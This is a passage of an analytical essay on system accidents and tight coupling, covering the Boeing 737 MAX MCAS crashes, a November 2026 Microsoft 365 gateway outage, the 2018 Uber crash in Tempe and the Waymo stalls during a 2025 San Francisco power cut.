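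Four minutes after lift-off, the crew checked an earlier caution light and read out "Left Alpha Vane", another name for the faulty sensor. They now knew which part had a fault, but the message did not connect it to the stabiliser. The cutout switches were soon back in the normal position, and the captain made two brief trim inputs. Five seconds later MCAS activated for the last time, and the recordings ended 23 seconds after that.

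### Why the safety assessment missed the combination

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing had assessed the risk of MCAS acting when it should not. Boeing moved the stabiliser in a flight simulator as MCAS would move it, and pilots judged how serious the effect was. They saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing was testing the effect of wrongful MCAS action whatever its cause, so it did not simulate a false sensor reading. The pilots therefore did not face the shaking column and disagreeing displays that such a reading could also produce.

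On both accident flights, other symptoms appeared before the stabiliser first moved. The control column had already been shaking for nearly two minutes on Lion Air 610 and for more than one minute on Ethiopian 302. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how several alerts would affect the pilots' responses.

Boeing rated the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Boeing reasoned that pilots would recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for one. But MCAS stopped after nine or ten seconds and could start again five seconds after the pilot had corrected it. Another function, speed trim, also moves the stabiliser automatically after take-off, so a turning trim wheel is not necessarily alarming. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts any nose-down trim. Boeing had to disable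 this protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS was supposed to lower the nose while the pilot was pulling back. The flight manual and training did not mention MCAS.

The rating determined how strict the equipment requirements would be, and a higher rating might have ruled out dependence on a single sensor. So an assumption about pilots affected the design of the wiring and software, and any weakness in that assumption carried over into the aircraft. The assumption was consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, which let manufacturers assume that pilots would promptly relieve heavy control forces.

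MCAS also became more powerful during development. Boeing first intended it for higher speeds, then revised it in March 2016 to act at low speeds too. The final version could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in one activation. Pilots evaluated the revised version in a simulator, and Boeing kept the same rating. According to Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the tests covered neither the full 2.5 degrees nor repeated activations. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests had covered movement to the maximum. Both accounts could be right if the tests used an earlier, smaller maximum. In either case, a simulator test of one movement is a poor guide to the effect of more than 20 in a row.

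More generally, when hazards are assessed one at a time, each can seem manageable because the pilot is assumed to face only that one. The engineers who added alarms at Milford Haven made much the same mistake. Other methods start with a failed part and trace everything it affects, as in the table above. The NTSB mentions such methods as options for safety assessments, but the stabiliser assessment it reviewed did not include the other effects of a false reading.

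The NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider all the alerts that might accompany a failure. It also asked for standards for diagnostic systems that would direct pilots to the most urgent action. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory". In 2009, Air France 447 had crashed into the Atlantic after blocked speed probes produced a series of failure messages that did not help the crew diagnose the problem.

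### An alert tied to an optional display

Boeing had specified an alert for exactly this fault, which was supposed to appear on every 737 MAX when the left and right angle-of-attack readings differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. According to KNKT, the software delivered to Boeing linked the alert to an optional display of the angle of attack. The alert therefore worked only for airlines that had chosen the option, about 20 per cent of them, and Lion Air was not one of these. This link was itself a complex interaction, unintended and invisible to pilots.

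Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. It judged that the missing alert did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020. A company review after the Lion Air crash reached the same conclusion. Boeing pointed out that pilots fly by speed, altitude and attitude, and that the procedure for the alert required no action from them.

That argument has some force for pilots in the air, who already had more alerts than they could use, but it is weaker for maintenance. If the alert had appeared on the flight to Jakarta, the crew could have reported it, and the engineer would have had a good reason to check the sensor instead of flushing the air-pressure equipment.

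### The dispute over the crews

The Ethiopian and American investigators disagreed publicly about how much the pilots contributed to the crash. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* gives the Ethiopian report's probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS". The head of the investigation, Amdeye Ayalew, blamed Boeing for not disclosing problems with MCAS early enough, according to Africanews' *State investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737-8 MAX crash* (2022).

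EAIB left the American comments out of its report, so NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them. The main complaint was that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. NTSB (2023) repeated it and objected to several findings. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, which had helped to read the flight recorders, also questioned the findings, according to Key.Aero's *Ethiopian 737 MAX crash report criticised by US and French investigators*. The French criticism is harder to dismiss because France had less at stake than Ethiopia, where the airline was based, or the United States, where the manufacturer was based.

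Some of the evidence supports the critics. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual change that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and stressed that the cutout switches should stay off for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines had made the change, but its crew turned the switches back on. The crew also left the thrust high, and the first officer had only 361 hours of flying experience. Indonesian investigators found deficiencies in the Lion Air crew's communication and manual flying, as well as distracting alerts, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*.

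The crew of the earlier flight to Jakarta landed safely with the same fault. Their captain turned the switches back on, but the nose-down movements returned almost at once and he turned the switches off again. When the crew of Ethiopian 302 turned the switches back on, the stabiliser was already badly out of position, and they had no time to turn them off again.

The pilots' mistakes are a weak defence of the design. Boeing's rating depended on pilots responding promptly and correctly, and NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that its 2019 report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The report therefore can't settle how much better they should have done. But if a design is safe only when pilots quickly pick the right problem out of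 half a dozen, its maker needs evidence that they can, and Boeing had not collected that evidence.

### A system accident or a design error?

Lion Air 610 looks at first like a system accident because one aircraft was affected by a badly set sensor, an unrecorded test, an incomplete log entry and a missing alert. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors and believed Boeing's part alone would not have caused the disaster.

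Ethiopian 302 weakens that interpretation. The airline, sensor fault and maintenance history were all different, yet a false reading again led MCAS to push the aircraft into a dive. The mishandled repair helps explain why Lion Air 610 took off with a false reading, but not why a false reading could bring down a 737 MAX. The earlier event at Davis-Besse provided similar evidence about Three Mile Island.

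As with Ariane 5, the several failures that Perrow's definition requires are hard to find. On both flights, one sensor gave a false reading and most of the functions that used it worked as designed. The designers could also have anticipated the interaction by putting together what Boeing already knew, which was that a false angle of attack would disturb the speed and altitude displays and that MCAS used the same angle. In the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, blamed Boeing's failure to ensure a safe design and the FAA's inadequate oversight.

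By Perrow's strict standard, then, these were preventable design errors. This is clearest for Ethiopian 302, because the FAA had described the danger in writing four months earlier. The interactions were still complex for the pilots, as they were for the crew at Three Mile Island.

### What the redesign decoupled

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report*. In October 2019, Boeing described three changes to MCAS. The system would turn on only if both sensors agreed, it would activate only once in response to a false reading, and pilots could always override it with the control column.

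The first change removed MCAS's dependence on a single sensor. When two sensors disagree, MCAS can't tell which one is wrong, but it can safely do nothing. The Gothenburg railway signals turn red on the same principle. Comparing the sensors would fail only if a shared cause disturbed both in the same way, the kind of failure that disabled the backup on Ariane 5.

The other two changes loosened the coupling. With a single activation, pilots have only one stabilizer movement to correct, and they can hold the nose up with the column while they find out what is wrong. On Ethiopian 302, the crew were pulling with all their strength after two activations, before they could investigate the problem.

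Even with these changes, the stall warning, the airspeed and altitude corrections and the control feel still depend on the sensor on their own side, so a false reading could still shake a control column and make the displays disagree. Boeing also promised software to make the sensor-disagreement alert work on every aircraft, so that pilots and engineers would at least have a message identifying the cause.

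## The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026: a shared gateway and automatic rerouting

In the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026, whenever a server stopped responding, protective software automatically sent its traffic to servers that still worked, and the extra traffic made many of those stop responding too. The software kept rerouting traffic when it would have been safer to stop, whereas Boeing's redesigned MCAS does nothing when its two sensors disagree.

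Microsoft 365 is a subscription package that includes Outlook, Word and the chat and meeting program Teams. The outage did the most harm to Exchange Online, the email and calendar service behind Outlook. Most users could not reach their mailboxes, and the disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on Thursday to 16:10 UTC on Friday, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) mentions problems in more than 70 countries, cancelled operations in British hospitals and an estimate of about $7 billion in losses.

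In an early statement, Microsoft called the cause of the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI", and its final report also ruled out both, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Almost all the public evidence comes from Microsoft. Charles Lamanna, an executive vice president, published a summary on 16 November, which Exame's *Por que o Outlook caiu?* (2026) prints in full. The final report followed on 20 November. The two accounts agree on how the failure spread but differ on some details.

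### One gateway for email and meetings

The servers that failed belonged to a network gateway, which receives users' connections and passes them to the right service. Microsoft runs two independent gateways of different design so that a service can switch to the other if one has problems, whereas Ariane 5's guidance units were identical.

Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive can use either gateway, but Exchange Online can use only the primary one, so the second gateway was no backup for email. It also made email more vulnerable, because problems on the second gateway could send Teams traffic to the primary one. The primary gateway then became a common-mode connection between meetings and email.

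### Four ordinary-looking conditions

In its final report, Microsoft (2026) attributes the outage to a latent defect and three operating conditions that would normally have been harmless together. A latent defect is a fault that has no effect until particular conditions occur together.

This bug arrived in July with a fix that Microsoft had written specifically for the gateway servers. The bug involved a lock, which lets only one task at a time use a shared resource. If many tasks want the resource at once, they have to queue, which programmers call lock contention. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains that work stalls while the tasks wait. In the gateway, the queue could use up a server's processor time and memory until the server stopped responding.

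Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they used a different mix of traffic and mostly ran on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. The newest and most powerful servers were the most vulnerable because they had more cores running tasks in parallel, so more tasks could reach the lock at once, and it admitted only one at a time.

Microsoft also released the change in stages over several weeks, which should reveal a bad change before it reaches everyone. The release procedure had failed in September 2020, when a defect sent an update to every stage at once, according to ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage*. The procedure worked in 2026, but the gateway then ran for more than three months without being under the conditions that would have exposed the change's defect.

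The Teams traffic arrived at 01:07 UTC on 12 November, about 15 hours before the outage. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage Leaves Engineers*, which draws on the final report, a routing problem in the eastern United States had caused delays in Teams, so Teams automatically moved to the primary gateway. Lamanna described such moves as part of normal operations.

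Nearly 14 per cent of the primary gateway's capacity was already offline. Lamanna blamed "an unrelated issue from the previous day" and said that routine maintenance was due to bring the servers back. The final report attributes the reduction to planned maintenance, and IBTimes UK adds that Microsoft was installing the latest version of the service. Both accounts could be partly true if a problem had interrupted or prompted the maintenance, but the final report deserves more weight because it replaced the preliminary one. Microsoft maintains that the missing capacity alone would have done no harm.

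The last condition was the time of day. Teams had moved just after eight in the evening, New York time, when traffic was probably well below its peak. The outage began at 11.20 the next morning, when North American offices were busy.

### Why there was less spare capacity than planned

If a fraction *f* of the servers is gone and traffic stays the same, each remaining server carries 1/(1 − *f*) times its normal load. With 14 per cent gone, each carries 1/0.86, or about 1.16, times its normal load. By its planners' measure, the gateway had enough spare capacity for that.

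The defect introduced a lower limit that those measurements did not show. Suppose, with invented figures, that at the daily peak a large server's processor is busy 50 per cent of the time and its lock 80 per cent, and that Teams adds 10 per cent to the gateway's traffic. The last column uses a standard formula for a simple queue with random arrivals. If the lock is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, the average number of tasks using it or waiting for it is *u*/(1 − *u*).

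| Situation at the daily peak | Load per server (normal = 1) | Processor busy | Lock busy | Average tasks at the lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All servers working, no Teams traffic | 1.00 | 50% | 80% | 4 |
| Teams traffic added | 1.10 | 55% | 88% | 7 |
| 14% of servers offline | 1.16 | 58% | 93% | 13 |
| Both | 1.28 | 64% | Over 100% | Grows without limit |

In the last row, tasks would reach the lock faster than it could admit them, so the queue would grow until the server failed. An engineer checking the processor would still see a third of its capacity unused. Neither the extra traffic nor the missing servers alone would cause the failure.

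The same figures show how the defect could go unnoticed. On a test machine with half as many cores and half as much traffic, the lock would be busy only about 51 per cent of the time even in the last row, with about one task at the lock on average. A large server would look just as healthy at night if traffic fell to half its peak.

### How rerouting spread the overload

When a gateway server stops responding, Microsoft's traffic management automatically sends its users to other servers. This works well for a fault confined to one machine, such as a broken disk, because the fault does not affect the servers that take over. In November the traffic itself triggered the fault, and the other servers had the same defect. Rerouting therefore sent each failed server's load to machines that were already close to failing for the same reason.

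The process also accelerated. In a group of 100 servers, losing the fifteenth adds about 1.4 per cent of a normal load to each remaining server, but losing the eightieth adds about 24 per cent. With 80 gone, each remaining server must carry five times its normal load, which few planners would provide for.

In the invented example, the remaining processors would be fully busy once 45 per cent of the servers were out of service. Any further loss would have overloaded even servers without the defect. So the defect may have been needed to start the cascade but not to continue it past that point.

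More than 80 per cent of the servers stopped responding, in less than two hours according to Lamanna. He was apparently counting servers across the whole gateway, whereas IBTimes UK and El Cronista, following the final report, apply the figure to North America. Losing 80 per cent of the servers would leave the rest with five times their normal load if they took all the traffic, but some traffic went to other regions, and Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive moved to the other gateway. Repeated connection attempts by people and programs would have raised the load again.

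The gateway consists of thousands of "capacity units", grouped into regions, with barriers that should keep a failure in one group from reaching the next. Lamanna wrote only that "a separate issue" had stopped the barriers from working. According to IBTimes UK's account of the final report, traffic management sent requests to other regions once North American capacity had run out. This suggests that a barrier can keep a broken server from directly disturbing its neighbours but can't contain an overload if another function is allowed to carry the traffic across.

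Microsoft had a similar problem a year earlier, in the October 2025 outage of Azure Front Door, its network for delivering web content. A faulty configuration made some of the network's servers fail and drop out of the shared pool. According to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*, traffic then became unbalanced across the remaining servers, and some regions without the original fault also slowed down.

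The November outage was partly a common-cause failure, since the gateway servers backed each other up and shared a defect. But the beta-factor model would describe it poorly, because most of the servers might have kept running if the first ones to fail had not passed on their traffic.

### Why the outage lasted almost a day

Engineers took three hours to understand the basic problem. El Cronista reports that by 19:20 UTC Microsoft had established that the trouble came from the number of missing servers and that traffic had not spiked. The two causes are easy to confuse because either one raises the load on each remaining server. Engineers at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had also misread an outage a year earlier, when they first suspected an attack.

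The defect was harder to find because the faulty code had been running since July, and engineers usually check recent changes first. In an early public statement, Microsoft blamed a network capacity upgrade and a recent network change.

Engineers also had too much scattered information. Amanda Silver, a Microsoft vice president, called the response a "fog of war" in a memo that Reuters saw. According to Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage raises questions*, engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats, while the diagnostic data they needed was spread across several tracking systems. The operators at Milford Haven had a similar difficulty with their alarms, although Microsoft had many more people working on the problem.

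After finding the defect, engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier code, because Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was months old. A server that had stopped responding could not accept the update directly, so engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to use.

Servers that returned too early failed again under the traffic that had been waiting for them. The example shows why servers could not return a few at a time. With Teams gone, more than 80 of every 100 unrepaired servers had to share the traffic to keep the lock in each from being busy all the time, and any smaller group would collapse. Repaired servers were limited only by their processors, so just over 50 were enough, or somewhat more while there was a backlog. Microsoft's engineers repaired large groups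 together, sometimes more than half of a region, and restored the traffic slowly.

By 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage began, they had reversed the change on part of the capacity. The main disruption ended nearly nine hours later.

Email was less affected than the gateway because messages can be delivered late. Exchange Online normally keeps trying to deliver a message for 24 hours, and the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft extended the retry period to 48 hours. It reported that no business messages were permanently lost, though some messages to long-inactive consumer mailboxes expired.

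### What Microsoft undertook to separate

Removing the July defect would prevent an exact repetition, but another defect could start the same kind of cascade, so Microsoft also promised to loosen the connections between servers. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled into a global Outlook* (2026) lists smaller failure zones, separate partitions of gateway capacity, a new way of distributing traffic and a different response when Teams has trouble. The internal memos also list load shedding, or refusing some requests so that the servers can handle the rest.

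Load shedding can work by refusing only a small share of requests if it begins early. In the last row of the table, refusing one request in eleven would bring the lock back to being busy 93 per cent of the time. Traffic management instead tried to find a server for every request. A hazard analysis of when rerouting would itself be dangerous might have led engineers to set a limit beforehand, above which requests would be refused.

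If Microsoft divided the gateway into ten sealed parts, a cascade in one would affect only about a tenth of the users. But a part that lost several servers could no longer use spare capacity from the other nine, so each would need more of its own, which would cost more. Like Perrow's chemical plant, a shared pool saves equipment in normal operation but makes the rare failure much larger.

Microsoft also set a target of resolving future incidents worldwide within an hour, and plans to use AI agents to help engineers analyse system health data. Jason Henderson, who runs the division responsible, acknowledged that it was not yet meeting this target. According to 365Fanatic, the planned work continues into 2027 and some of it has no date.

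### How well the outage fits Perrow's definition

Perrow's definition of a system accident fits this outage better than it fits Ariane 5 or the 737 MAX crashes. Several separate things went wrong: the July fix contained a defect, a routing problem displaced Teams traffic, and the barriers between groups of servers failed. The gateway had tolerated the defect for months and could have handled either the Teams traffic or the missing servers by itself. Expert engineers then needed three hours to work out what kind of failure it was.

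Coupling was tight within the gateway, where automatic rerouting gave nobody time to consider whether it was helping. It was looser elsewhere, since messages could queue and Teams could move. It was looser still among cash machines at the turn of the year 2000, because a machine that failed did not send its work to the next one.

The outage is harder to fit to Perrow's stricter standard, under which nobody makes a large, avoidable mistake. Microsoft concentrated its load tests on its weaker machines, although the stronger ones were also carrying customers' traffic. A year earlier, it had also seen redistributed traffic spread an outage. In Silver's memo, Lamanna describes the component as having had "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures", which may mean that this long record had made people less worried about it.

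Still, testing the newer machines alone might not have been enough. The test would also have needed the right traffic mix and a load close to the peak, with many servers missing. Engineers could have tested that combination if they had thought of it, and it involved no more conditions than the software failures that NIST studied. The spread of the failure was easier to foresee than the defect, because engineers could have asked, without knowing about the lock, what would happen if the gateway kept moving traffic away from servers that were failing from overload.

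## Automated cars in Tempe, 2018, and San Francisco, 2025: learned perception meets written rules

The bug behind the Microsoft outage was in human-written code, so engineers could eventually find it by reading the code. That helps less with learned components, which can also fail in a way that a fixed design cannot. Control engineers encountered an early example, called bursting, in the 1970s and 1980s.

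### Controllers that drifted while nothing happened

A thermostat follows a fixed rule. An adaptive controller also estimates how the system it controls responds to its signals, and revises that estimate as it runs. This lets it manage a system that nobody has measured exactly. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes how such a controller could work well for a long time, suddenly start oscillating, and then become stable again.

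This happens because a steady plant provides too little information to determine the estimates. Suppose the controller predicts that the next reading will be *a* times the present reading plus *b* times its control signal. Both numbers are really 0.5, and the target reading is 1. While the plant stays on target, the reading and the signal both equal 1, so the data show only that *a* and *b* add up to 1. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore fit the data as well as the true values do. Small disturbances can push the estimates from the true values towards 0.9 and 0.1 while the reading hardly moves.

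With the right estimates, the controller corrects any error in one step. With estimates of 0.9 and 0.1, it underestimates the effect of its own signal and overcorrects. An error of 0.01 becomes −0.04 at the next step, then 0.16, then −0.64. In this example, errors start to grow once the estimate of *b* falls below 0.25. The oscillation makes the reading and the signal vary, so only the true values fit the data, and the estimates recover.

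Engineers call signals "persistently exciting" if they vary enough for an adaptive controller to estimate its parameters accurately. Without such signals, disturbances can produce large bursts of error, according to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021). Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) studied a similar slow drift and called it a new phenomenon, not observed in feedback systems with fixed parameters. *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) traced bursts to several widely known algorithms and suggested ways to avoid them. Williams and Yampolskiy write that designers had no way of predicting bursting, because it appears only when the controller runs a real plant, but given the 1985 work on bursts, that could only be true of the first designers.

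In the example, the formula for the control signal is correct and the fitted numbers agree with all the recent data, but using them together causes the oscillation. A test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona used both software that labelled objects and written rules for using the labels. Together, the two failed in a way that neither would have alone.

### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

At 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo sport utility vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An experimental driving system fitted by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was controlling the car, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records.

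The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal assigned to objects with that label. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along the lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as standing still. If a predicted path crossed the car's own path, the system changed its plan.

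Uber's engineers had also written a rule for changed labels. When an object received a new label, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None, at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
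| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along that lane and standing still | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | A plan to steer round to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Braking suppressed for one second, at 43 mph |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | An audible alert and a plan to slow gradually |
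| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Safety driver turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The car had begun to slow slightly before the emergency, but only because its route included a right turn ahead.

### How a changing label removed the prediction

The system mislabelled the woman throughout and never classified her as a pedestrian. But from 5.6 seconds before impact it had detected an object in the road, and the object's steady movement towards the car's lane was dangerous whatever it was.

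Under the rule about changed labels, each new label left the system with only one usable position, which cannot show a direction, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. At a brisk five feet a second, the woman would have walked about 18 feet sideways between the second and eighth rows of the table, but the repeated label changes kept the system from using that movement as a whole.

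The rule explains only part of the failure. The bicycle label lasted for about a second, long enough for the woman to walk some five feet, but the system still predicted that she would travel along the next lane because of the goal it assigned to bicycles. So it predicted no movement when the label changed and movement in the wrong direction when the label didn't. Neither prediction put her in the car's path until it was almost too late.

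A test that measures only the accuracy of the labels could easily miss this problem. Suppose two classifiers each label the same object 50 times and get 10 labels wrong, so both are 80 per cent accurate. The label changes only twice if the first classifier makes its mistakes in a row, but it can change 20 times if the second makes them one at a time. The second classifier then makes the system discard the object's history ten times as often.

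A test of path prediction alone could also miss the problem. An engineer would naturally use correct, steady labels in such a test, so the rule about changed labels would never apply. The system could even predict that a person would cross the road outside a crosswalk, if it kept labelling that person as a pedestrian. Only a test of both parts together, with an object that was hard to classify, would have shown what the rule did.

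The rule was safe only if labels seldom changed, and a woman walking beside a bicycle at night produced readings that made them change. The rule may have seemed sensible to the engineers because a new label might mean that the sensors had picked up a second object near the first, in which case the first object's history would be misleading.

### Why the car did not brake

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than about 0.7 g, or a faster increase in braking than the system allowed. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Uber expected the safety driver to take over in a real emergency, but no alert sounded when the delay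 began.

After the delay, the system would brake as hard as it was allowed to if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

The one-second delay probably mattered less than it seems to. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began, and the system had already lost most of the time in which it could have stopped comfortably. The system could increase its braking only gradually, so braking at once would have reduced the speed at impact only from 39 mph to about 35. Uber later allowed braking to increase four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. These estimates ignore any lag in the brakes, so they are somewhat optimistic.

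The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own system was driving, to avoid two complex interactions. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the test car was travelling at about the highest speed at which the system was designed to brake for pedestrians. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, provided more independent evidence by recreating the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy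 or slowed a lot before hitting it.

The safety driver was the last safeguard. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond.

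### The case that Tempe was mainly bad management

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had led it to assess risks poorly, supervise its drivers ineffectively and do too little about their tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. On this view, the changing labels are a technical detail, less important than the company's carelessness.

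Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no manager whose only job was safety. About five months before the Tempe crash, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

The company also knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its drivers routinely met such pedestrians and trained with motorised dummy pedestrians. Yet the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. One part of the company was preparing drivers for an event that another part had left out of the program, much as the engineers who understood the danger at Davis-Besse failed to get their warning to other operators. By Perrow's strict standard, the company's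 knowledge of such crossings rules out a system accident.

Still, bad management explains why the safeguards failed better than it explains why the car needed them. An attentive driver would probably have saved the woman's life, but the program would still have contained the rule about changed labels. The NTSB notes that people are very poor at watching automatic systems for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. So if a company relies on its drivers to catch such interactions, they will become less reliable at it as the software improves.

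Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians who cross anywhere. Uber removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision. It also changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting commands, so that Uber's and Volvo's braking systems could both stay on.

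In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version of the software from September 2018 classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This suggests that the changes worked together, but it doesn't show how much the new rule about history contributed, because the labels had also improved.

### San Francisco loses its traffic lights

Every Volvo in Uber's fleet ran the same software as the one that crashed, so all of them had the same fault. Only one crashed that night because the fault led to a crash only in combination with a pedestrian whose label kept changing, and only one car encountered her. In San Francisco on 20 December 2025, a single event affected hundreds of driverless taxis at once.

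A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But as Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains, a car may request a confirmation check from the company's remote staff before it crosses. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a sharp rise in requests created a backlog.

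Waymo (2026) gave the timing in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more requests than usual, and answers took longer than normal. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

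Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that were counted as needing outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and Waymo had to retrieve the car manually in the rest. The company cautions that the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, and that nobody can be sure a car needed help without reviewing each stop.

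### Why the backlog grew

The remote service was a common-mode connection for the whole fleet. A small staff can normally help many cars because the cars need help at different times, but the power cut made them need it at the same time.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 800 cars each send one request per hour of driving, and ten people each take 30 seconds to answer a request. The staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour and the cars send at most 800, so cars rarely wait long. If a power cut triples the request rate, 800 moving cars would send 2,400 requests an hour, twice what the staff can answer. Each car then gets an answer every 40 minutes on average. It drives for 20 of those minutes and waits for the other 20, so about half the fleet is standing still at any moment.

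A planner who studied only ordinary days could conclude that ten people were plenty, the same mistake as assuming that backups fail independently.

The rule that a car should wait for its answer is also sensible for one car. An unnecessary stop delays traffic by a minute or two, while crossing at the wrong moment could kill someone. Waymo said that it had introduced the checks out of caution during its early deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. So the rule had become less safe as the company grew, which required no change in the rule or in how a car recognised dark signals. The alignment function on Ariane 5 was likewise a precaution kept after the conditions it was designed for had changed.

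The power cut also affected Waymo in other ways. At about 3 pm, the company had begun returning cars to its depots because some of its own buildings had lost power. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, which could seriously affect cars that depend on remote help. However, Waymo cites the number of requests in its explanation, not lost connections.

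### Fire engines and a busy hotline

A stopped car is fairly safe for its passengers but can block everyone behind it. At a Commission conference in January 2026, a Waymo representative said stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. Another car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and a third blocked a unit on its way to a fire. Seven of the reports described Waymo cars blocking public transport.

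Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totalling more than two and a half hours. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised for the disruption at a hearing in March and said that the surge in requests had delayed both remote assistance and answers on the hotline. If so, the surge that left cars standing in the road also slowed the hotline that firefighters needed to get them moved.

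SFMTA points out that the city's staff were busy with the emergency and probably left many incidents out of its figures. It also acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, which raised emergency calls by about 40 per cent. But reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking new passengers, which did not clear the cars that were already stuck.

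### One car or a whole fleet

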